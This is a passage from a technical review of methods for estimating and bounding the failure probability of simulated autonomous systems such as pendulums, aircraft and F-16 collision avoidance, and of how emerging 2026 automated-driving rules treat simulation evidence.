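where Eₖ is the average over samples from distribution k. Multiplying these ratios leads from p(x), whose total is 1, to the failure probability. Because each ratio uses samples from both neighbours, it is less sensitive to regions that only one of them covers well. A normalising flow, a neural network that computes a reversible change of variables, reshapes each distribution so that gradient-based sampling can move through it more easily. According to *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, this requires a differentiable simulator, which may not be available. As with Hamiltonian sampling, the samples also have to reach every failure mode.

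### Proposals that depend on the state

A tester who can read the simulator's state can choose each disturbance as the run unfolds, so there is no need for a proposal over whole trajectories. For the pendulum, such a proposal can add a push to the left whenever the pendulum already leans left. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train two neural networks that take the current state and return the centre and spread of a Gaussian for the next disturbance. The weight of a rollout is then a product over time steps:

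w = [p(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] · [p(x₂ | s₂) / q(x₂ | s₂)] · …

Any randomness the simulator adds itself is the same under p and q, so it cancels. The method, unlike the seed-based version of stress testing, therefore does not need x to contain all the randomness.

Training maintains a set of rollouts that gradually become more like failures. In each round, the current proposal generates one candidate for each rollout in the set. The candidate replaces the existing rollout with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights, multiplied by a smooth score that is close to 1 for failures and close to 0 for clearly safe rollouts. The networks then learn to make the disturbances in the updated set more probable. The final estimate uses all the rollouts generated during training.

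Delecki and colleagues compared the method with random sampling, a cross-entropy method that ignores the state, and an earlier method that learns its proposal by reinforcement learning. They ran each method for 10 trials per system, with 50,000 rollouts per trial. The last four columns give the mean absolute error as a percentage of the reference probability.

| System | Disturbance values per run | Reference P(fail) | Random | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
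|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian | 500 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method's estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials. Its learned proposal distribution favored pushes in one direction, so the method missed one of the two ways the pendulum could fall. Repeating the search would not have revealed the error, because every trial gave nearly the same wrong estimate.

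The state-dependent method had the smallest error on all four systems. The reference values come from 10 million random rollouts each and have standard errors of 4% to 7%, so the method's remaining errors on three of the systems cannot be distinguished from error in the reference values. The result is weaker for collision avoidance, where an error of 18% against 26% falls short of the paper's claim of at most half the variability of the alternatives.

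The method needs to observe the system's state, though not necessarily all of it. In this test, the pendulum's state includes only the angle and its rate of change, so the proposal cannot favor stronger pushes when time is running out. As long as the disturbance probabilities are right, the weights remain correct, so the missing information makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it. The method is also limited by its Gaussian proposal, which has only one peak and so cannot represent the ideal proposal for an upright pendulum, which has one peak for pushes to the left and another for pushes to the right.

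### Learning the failures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can represent far more complicated shapes. In training, a program gradually adds random noise to examples until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into new examples. Image generators use the same principle. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* applies it to disturbance trajectories and gives the network a desired robustness as an extra input. The algorithm needs only rollouts and their robustness:

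1. Draw trajectories from p(x), run the system on them, and train the model on the results.
2. Set a threshold at the robustness that the most dangerous half of the rollouts reach (30% for the hardest problem).
3. Ask the model for trajectories with robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
4. Run the system on them to find their true robustness, and add them to the data.
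5. Lower the threshold to match the new rollouts, retrain the model on all the data below the previous threshold, and return to step 3.
6. Stop when the threshold reaches the failure level.

Asking for a range of values in step 3 helps because the training data contains few or no failures at first. The model can learn how trajectories change as robustness falls and extend that pattern a little further each round. On the two-corner problem, training took four rounds with the robustness input and eight without it.

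On five test problems, the researchers measured how well each method's samples matched failures found by random sampling. The table gives the time a single processor core would need to generate that reference data.

| Problem | Numbers in x | Random runs | Estimated P(fail) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 2 | 10 million | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ as printed | 0 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 20 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 |
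| Car at an intersection | 96 | 6 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 2 billion | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 520 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 10 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 |

The diffusion method used 50,000 runs on each of the first two problems and 100,000 on each of the others. The two methods it was compared with, adaptive stress testing and a cross-entropy method with two Gaussians, used the same number of runs.

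The main measure was coverage. For each of 1,000 reference failures, the researchers found its five nearest neighbours among the other reference failures. Coverage is the share of reference failures that have a generated sample at least as close as the fifth neighbour. The results on the two largest problems were:

| | Lander: coverage | Lander: failure rate | F-16: coverage | F-16: failure rate |
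|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Cross-entropy | None | 0 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Stress testing | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.002 | 0.41 |

On the lander, stress testing produced the most failures but covered only 3% of the reference set. Most of its samples were nearly identical, as expected from a method that searches for a single most likely failure. The diffusion model revealed far more about how the lander fails, but a tester who compared the two by failure rate would have preferred stress testing.

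This is strong evidence that a black-box method can find several failure modes in hundreds of dimensions, including failures that occur about once in two million runs. Random testing with the same 100,000 runs would probably have found none of those rare failures. But the simulators for all five problems are fast enough to find reference failures by brute force. If a simulator is too slow for that, the tester cannot calculate coverage, and high coverage on the lander does not guarantee high coverage on other problems.

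The paper also does not use the samples to estimate a failure probability. Such an estimate requires the density q(x) of every trajectory, and a diffusion model generates samples more easily than it calculates their density. The paper mentions the potential to compute likelihoods as an advantage of diffusion models, but small errors in the model's density could still accumulate over 1,200 dimensions and make the weights very uneven. High coverage would help with the problem of missed modes, but it would not show that the weights were well behaved.

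### Tilting towards failure

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model once on ordinary runs and then steer it. The model generates an input and the resulting system behaviour together, as a pair z. A second network, trained on the rollouts so far, gives each pair a score S(z) that should be higher for runs closer to failure. The method samples from

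p_β(z) ∝ p_θ(z) · e^(β · S(z))

where p_θ is the learned distribution and β sets how strongly the score counts. In theory, this is the smallest change to p_θ that raises the average score by a given amount. The system itself runs only on a selected input, so every failure the search reports is real.

The authors prove that tilting makes failures more common if they tend to rank higher than safe runs. More precisely, for any score level, a failure must be at least as likely as a safe run to exceed it. A stronger condition is that every failure scores at least m higher than every safe run. In that case,

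P_β(fail) ≥ 1 / ( 1 + e^(−βm) · (1 − P) / P )

where P is the failure probability under p_θ. In the two-corner example, βm would have to be about 12.5 to make half the samples fail. (A corollary in the paper compares only the lowest score in each group, which is not enough. Some safe runs could then score higher than every failure, and strong tilting would favour them.)

The experiments support the ranking condition. On two gear-change requirements for the automatic transmission, many inputs have the same robustness, so the score cannot rank them. Tilting never found a violation of these requirements, while FReaK, the surrogate-based tool, found one every time. On a requirement that five cars keep their distance, tilting found a violation in all 10 attempts, after 10 to 18 runs on average, compared with about 110 for FReaK. Tilting also needed 4,000 training examples, so FReaK used less data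 overall for a single requirement, though a trained model can be reused for many requirements on the same system.

Khandait and colleagues present their method as a form of importance sampling but use it only to find failures. They emphasise that p_θ need not represent the real system faithfully. This is an advantage for falsification but would be a serious problem for estimating a failure probability, because the importance weights would correct the samples to the learned distribution rather than to real operating conditions. They also warn that a larger β can magnify errors in the learned model.

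### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Missing a failure mode makes the estimate too low, so Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound. Their method, Deep-PrAE, requires that if a disturbance trajectory causes a failure, any trajectory in which every disturbance is at least as extreme in the same direction also causes one. All milder versions of a safe trajectory must therefore be safe too.

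The first stage runs the system on trajectories from any earlier search. Each safe trajectory defines a box of milder ones that the tester can also count as safe. A neural network learns to separate safe trajectories from failures, and the program adjusts the network's threshold until every trajectory the network labels safe lies inside the boxes. The remaining region contains every failure, including modes the search never found.

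The second stage estimates the probability of that region. An optimiser first finds all the region's dominating points, which are the most likely points in its different parts. It can do this systematically because the network is piecewise linear. The proposal has one component at each dominating point, so it covers every part of the learned region, unlike the single Gaussian, which missed a corner.

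The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the result is not below the true failure probability by more than a chosen percentage. It requires that:

- the failures have the shape described above;
- p(x) is known and its tails are light, as with a Gaussian;
- the learned region meets the technical conditions for efficient importance sampling.

The two-corner example has the required shape, but the pendulum may not. A strong push to the right followed by a weak push to the left might topple it, while a stronger second push might keep it upright. The more extreme trajectory would then be the safe one. A box drawn from it would contain a failure, so the result might no longer be an upper bound.

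Arief and colleagues also applied the method to a car that follows another for 60 s while the leading car's acceleration changes randomly 15 times. They checked the shape of the failures by plotting pairs of the first five disturbances, with the others fixed. All the plots looked suitable, but they cover only a small part of the possibilities. The method found 42 dominating points, while using the boxes directly produced 5,644. Arief and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 simulation runs, or 400 s, would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for random testing. Their 1% relative error describes how precisely the method estimates the bound, not how close the bound is to the true rate. In a simpler test with a known answer, the bound was up to 2.5 times too high.

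### When p(x) is wrong

None of these methods can correct an error in the disturbance model. The two-corner example shows how sensitive the result can be:

| Change to p(x) | P(fail) | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 10% smaller | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.10 times |
| Original | 3.64 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Noise 1% larger | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 times |
| Noise 10% larger | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 times |
| Same spread, but a Laplace distribution | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28 times |

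A tester who estimates the spread from 50 recorded values should expect an error of about 10%. With 5,000 values the error falls to about 1%, but the tester still has to assume the distribution's shape. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so extreme values are more common. Telling such tails apart requires data on the rare disturbances that cause failures, and those data are the hardest to collect.

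Assuming independence between time steps can matter far more. In the diffusion study, the pendulum's two failure modes corresponded to a nearly constant torque to the left or right. The lander's failures came from nearly constant errors in its measured position and orientation, which made it drift. Yet the pendulum's disturbance model draws each torque independently, so a long series of pushes in the same direction is extremely unlikely under that model.

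On a real machine, a series of disturbances or measurement errors in the same direction could have an ordinary cause, such as a steady wind or a badly calibrated sensor. Suppose a system fails when the average of 100 measurement errors exceeds 0.5, and each error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If all 100 measurements share the same error, the probability is 0.31, about a million times higher.

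Adding a much smaller constant offset, with a spread of 0.1, to each sensor's independent errors still raises the failure probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 700 times the original. A run of 100 measurements cannot reveal such an offset, because random errors alone shift the average by about as much.

### What the probability can support

Supporters of probability estimation can answer that certification needs a failure probability, because a list of failures cannot show whether a system meets a required failure rate. Corso and colleagues describe failure probability as important for acceptance and certification. Stating p(x) also lets others challenge its assumptions. If someone proposes a different model p′(x), the tester can often reuse the existing rollouts with weights p′(x)/q(x). In the two-corner example, the tester could report the whole range in the table without running the system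 again.

Reweighting the rollouts works only if the proposal distribution covers the failures that matter under the new model. Rollouts with independent errors almost never contain a constant offset, so reweighting them cannot show how the system responds to one. The tester would have to add the offset to x, give the offset a probability distribution, and run the search again.

Those who prefer falsification conclude that a tester without good data on disturbances should not report a probability. A failure of the simulated system remains a failure whatever p(x) is. An engineer shown the near-constant torque can check whether steady winds occur and improve the controller if they do. But the engineer must still decide which failures deserve attention, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely they are.

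Errors in p(x) may affect two versions of a system differently, so the estimated probabilities can be unreliable even for comparing them. Suppose controller A fails when the average of 100 errors exceeds 0.5, and controller B fails when any single error exceeds 5.5. If the errors are independent, A fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, so A looks about seven times safer. If the same error repeats all 100 times, A fails 31% of the time and B only about once in 50 million runs. The comparison is reliable only if the ranking stays the same under every disturbance model consistent with the available data.

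## What can be concluded when no failure is found

Methods for estimating the probability of failure start from failures that a search has found, but many searches find none, as in most of the two-aircraft encounters in the ACAS X study. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

According to Corso and colleagues, a system counts as safe if testers find no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. Sitorus and colleagues give almost the same definition but write "finite exploration", which even a single run would satisfy. How much exploration is adequate depends on how the testers chose the runs and what else they know about the system.

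### Independent runs

Suppose the tester draws every disturbance trajectory independently from p(x). If the system fails with probability p, one run passes with probability 1 − p, and N runs all pass with probability

(1 − p)^N

For p = 10⁻⁴, this falls to 5% when

N = log 0.05 / log 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 failure-free runs exclude a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or higher at 95% confidence, meaning that a system with such a probability would pass the test at most 5% of the time. In general, N failure-free runs exclude probabilities above about 3/N, so excluding one in a million takes about 3 million runs. The satellite model needs 84 minutes per run, so even 30,000 runs would take almost five years on one computer.

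Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the same purpose. Their formula limits the chance of a misleading result to

2 · e^(−2N·p₀²)

where p₀ is the failure probability to exclude. Setting this to 5% for p₀ = 10⁻⁴ gives about 184 million runs, roughly 6,000 times as many. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including quantities that vary much more than a failure count that is nearly always zero. As a result, its exponent contains p₀², while the exact calculation depends on p₀ itself. The gap is small for common failures (185 runs against 29 when p₀ is 0.1) and enormous for rare ones. A tester who relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that random testing could not exclude a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ in any reasonable time.

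Corso and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version, which starts with a belief about the failure probability, called a prior, and updates it after each run. A prior that treats all values as equally likely again requires about 30,000 runs. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, requires about 19,200. This difference comes entirely from the prior, so a developer who uses a prior to shorten the tests has to justify it.

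The calculation uses only whether each run passed or failed, not the dynamics function f, so it works equally well for 50 torques or 5,000, and for a controller with memory, thresholds or a large neural network. It does require a correct p(x), independent draws and the same version of the system in every run. The simulator must also draw any hidden noise afresh for each run. If the tester fixes the noise seed to make runs repeatable, all 30,000 runs use the same noise sequence.

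Ordinary development can break the rule about versions. If a failure appears after 20,000 runs and the team fixes the fault, the 20,000 passes count only for the old version, and the team has to start again from zero with new draws. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A version that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team that tests 14 such versions has about a 51% chance that at least one passes.

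### Runs chosen by a search

The formula does not apply to an adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose the next input. Its runs are not draws from p(x), and they can all come from the same small region.

Suppose one disturbance trajectory in 100 causes a failure, and the robustness has two local minima, one a failure and the other a near miss. If a local search would settle on the near miss from 90% of starting points, a single search of 30,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding no failure. With 30,000 independent draws, that chance would be about 10⁻¹³¹. Extending the local search doesn't help, because it stays near the same minimum.

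Restarting from new random points helps. Thirty searches of 1,000 runs each would all miss the failure only about 4% of the time. The same formula applies to whole searches, so the chance that all k searches miss is (1 − r)^k, where r is the chance that one search finds a failure. But the tester doesn't know r for a system whose failures are unknown.

A tester can estimate r by planting faults in the system and measuring what fraction the search finds. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the system contains a certain kind of fault. If the search finds 80% of planted faults of that kind, an empty result lowers the chance to 17%. If it finds only 20% of them, an empty result lowers it to 44%. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The success rate can also differ greatly between tools, as the competition results for the steam condenser showed.

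If importance sampling draws from a proposal q(x) and finds no failures, the estimated failure probability and its estimated standard error are both zero, however few draws the tester made. The tester can still calculate a valid upper bound if the proposal was fixed in advance and the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the distribution in operation, can never exceed a known number W. The failure probability in operation is then at most W times the failure probability under the proposal, so N draws without a failure exclude values above about 3W/N at 95% confidence.

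If a tenth of the draws come from p(x), W is 10, and excluding a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes 300,000 draws. About 30,000 of these come from p(x), and those alone would have been enough. The directed draws may find failures, but if they find none, they add nothing to this guarantee. A tester who wants both the directed search and the guarantee can run the search during development and then a separate batch of independent runs on the final version.

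### A limit on how fast robustness changes

Independent runs can never exclude failures completely. To do that without a proof from equations, a tester needs to know how much the robustness ρ can change between tested inputs. Suppose that for any two inputs

|ρ(x) − ρ(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the safety margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If a tested input has a margin of m, every input closer than m/L must also be safe. If every permitted input lies that close to a tested one, the system has no failures.

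For the pendulum, let the distance between two lists of torques be the largest difference at any one step, and suppose L is 2 rad per N m. A run that starts upright with no torque has a margin of 0.5 rad. That single run proves that the pendulum cannot topple from the same start if the torque stays below 0.25 N m in magnitude at every step.

Covering torques up to 0.5 N m takes far more tests. With ten evenly spaced values for each torque, every permitted input is within 0.05 N m of a tested one, so the proof works if every test has a margin above 0.1 rad. But ten values for each of 50 torques make 10⁵⁰ tests, which would take about 3 × 10³³ years at a billion tests per second.

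A coarser grid would not solve the problem. With two values per torque, there would still be about 10¹⁵ tests, and each would need a margin above 0.5 rad, which is more than the pendulum can have. Holding each torque for a full second would reduce the ten-value grid to 100,000 tests, but the proof would then cover only torques held this way.

A reliable L is also hard to find. The steepest change seen in test runs shows only that L is at least that large, because a narrow dip could lie between any two tested points. DryVR fits a similar constant to its runs, so its guarantee is statistical rather than a proof. A value of L that is guaranteed to be large enough has to come from the system's equations or code, and a tester who has those can often use reachability analysis instead.

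For some controllers, no finite L is large enough for every pair of errors. In the earlier example of the car that brakes once its sensor reads below 20 m, two almost equal sensor errors can lead to final gaps that differ by 2 m. That is 200 times the difference between the errors if they differ by 1 cm, and 2,000 times if they differ by 1 mm. The ratio grows without limit as the errors get closer together.

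The argument can still hold if the tester knows that such decisions lower the robustness by no more than J in total. Each test must then have a margin greater than L times the distance, plus J. If the car can miss only one braking check, J is 2 m, which may be acceptable, but if it can miss ten in a row, J is 20 m and the test is useless for most traffic. The tester has to know the controller's decision logic to find J.

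### What coverage measures leave out

A tester with neither p(x) nor L can still measure how thoroughly the tests cover the space of possible inputs. One measure in the survey by Corso and colleagues is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. If L is known and the dispersion is smaller than m/L, where m is the smallest margin in any test, the Lipschitz argument shows that there are no failures. Without L, dispersion gives the size of the largest gap but doesn't show whether the gap contains a failure.

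Because dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, Corso and colleagues describe a version that uses a grid with spacing δ:

coverage = 1 − average of min(d, δ)/δ over all grid points

Test coverage can be scored by laying a grid over the input space and measuring the distance from each grid point to the nearest test. Suppose the input is two torques, each between −0.5 and 0.5 N m, and the tester tries all 121 combinations on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 N m. The coverage on that grid is 1, a perfect score. On a grid with half that spacing, the same tests occupy 121 of 441 points, and the coverage is 0.27. The score therefore depends on the spacing the tester chooses, and a perfect score does not rule out failures between grid points.

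Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is usually defined over all boxes that start at the same corner of the input space, as the largest difference between a box's share of the tests and its share of the volume. Coverage is 1 minus this discrepancy. For the pendulum's 50 torques, a coverage of 0.99 is possible even if no test keeps every torque below 0.41 N m, because the untested box spans 91% of each torque's range but contains only 1% of the total volume.

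Both measures also weight all parts of the input space equally, so high coverage can leave ordinary operation almost untested. If the torques are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 N m, all 50 stay within ±0.3 N m in about 87% of operational runs. That region makes up 8 × 10⁻¹² of the volume between −0.5 and 0.5 N m. A tester who spread tests evenly over that volume would need over 100 billion on average for one to fall inside the region.

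Coverage of the state space is more practical for long runs, since the pendulum has only two physical state variables however many torques act on it. But if many states are unreachable, coverage stays low however long the search runs. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy by Esposito and colleagues (2004), which is to stop when additional samples barely increase coverage. Slow growth can mean that the search has reached every state it can, or that it keeps revisiting the same states while missing others. For example, a tree search that keeps choosing torques that cancel out will hold the pendulum near upright and stop finding new states, even if other torques would topple it.

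Coverage is still useful for deciding where to test next. A large untested region is a good reason to keep testing, but covering it does not show that the system is safe.

### What an outside assessor can check

A developer can often choose which of these arguments to make, but an outside assessor may lack the access they require. Sitorus and colleagues describe this problem for ships, where suppliers may conceal how their modules work. A common interface lets an assessor run the modules together and read the outputs each supplier chooses to expose. One of the study's authors works at Det Norske Veritas, which certifies ships.

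Sitorus and colleagues use a search that steers several other ships toward a collision with the ship under test. When one of these ships nears its current waypoint, a neural network with memory picks its next waypoint. They report that the trained search remains effective when they replace the collision avoidance system with another version. This would suit an assessor who has to compare several versions without seeing their code.

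The project's history also shows how to treat a search that finds no failure. An earlier version of the search controlled one opposing ship and found near-collisions but no collisions. Its developers suggested adding more ships instead of concluding that the collision avoidance system was safe, and the new version includes them.

The access needed depends on what the assessor wants to conclude:

| Evidence | What it can support | What the assessor needs |
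|---|---|---|
| Proof from equations | No failure within stated limits | Equations and the controller's parameters |
| Tests with a known L | No failure within stated limits | A value of L that someone has derived from the design |
| N failure-free independent runs | Failure probability below about 3/N, at 95% confidence | A program to run, p(x) and the data behind it |
| Directed search that finds nothing | A lower chance of the kinds of fault it usually finds | A program to run, a robustness score and tests with planted faults |
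| High coverage | No large untested region, by the chosen measure | Input ranges, or the visible state for state-space coverage |

Independent runs require the least knowledge of the design, because the assessor needs only a compiled file to run the system. But the developer may hold the best data on disturbances, such as recordings of how other drivers behave. Those data can matter more than the source code to an assessor who wants to bound the failure probability. If the supplied p(x) leaves out the dangerous disturbances, even 30,000 properly conducted runs will support the wrong conclusion.

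An assessor could also let the developer do the runs, then repeat a random sample of them. Suppose the system fails once in 1,000 runs, but the developer reports that all 30,000 runs passed. About 30 of those reported passes are false. If the assessor repeats 100 runs, the chance of including at least one of the false passes is only about 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the assessor must repeat about 2,850 runs. The simulator must also be exactly repeatable, or an honest report could look false.

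Random seeds could make such checks easier. The Stanford AI Lab suggests that seed-based search may suit organisations that don't want to reveal how their system works. For the statistical test, an assessor could choose the seeds after the developer has frozen the software, so the developer could not tune the system to those runs.

The ACAS X study, which tested prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, is the closest published example of a regulator using failure search. Google DeepMind's search for unsafe robot behaviour in generated videos is an example of a developer using it.

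### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted its first global framework for automated driving systems. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the framework includes Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation. Neither automatically became law everywhere. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country that is party to the relevant agreement decides through its own process whether to incorporate a global technical regulation.

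The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is still a draft. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object. The regulation will be adopted at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the new rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote.

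UN News reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. According to the law firm Sidley, authorities would judge under the draft global regulation whether the simulations and other evidence were suitable, and could require demonstrations, audits or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal from two weeks before the vote that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

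Credibility rules address whether a simulated run resembles a real one, but not whether the tests included the dangerous cases. Even with a perfectly realistic simulator, testers can miss a failure if they never run a scenario that triggers it.

The framework leaves manufacturers to argue much of what can be concluded when a search finds no failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence) and monitoring in service. A manufacturer that reports finding no failure therefore has to explain why its search would probably have found one if there were one.

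Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they could consider the system's description and the claims in its safety case when choosing scenarios. They could test inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system is designed for, and could use simulation within the limits of the tools. Under an SAE proposal from the same month, also on GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor could ask the manufacturer for evidence on more scenarios, and confirmatory tests would check the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing. The guidance on these points is not final, but it may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

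Confirmatory tests suit that purpose better than they suit measuring safety. If an assessor drew 100 scenarios at random from p(x) and the system passed them all, the result would rule out only failure probabilities above about 3%. If the assessor picks the scenarios deliberately, passing them all does not support even that limit.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving automated driving systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on assessing the credibility of virtual test tools. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) covers testing for type approval. The UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, also has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case.

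*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology. The requirement to monitor vehicles in service supports that view, because real driving supplies evidence that simulation cannot. The disturbances occur on real roads, so nobody has to estimate their distribution p(x).

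However, such evidence accumulates slowly. To rule out a crash rate of one per 10 million hours at 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a crash. This would take a thousand cars, each driving 10 hours a day, about eight years. Strictly speaking, the count would restart after any software update that changed how the cars drive.
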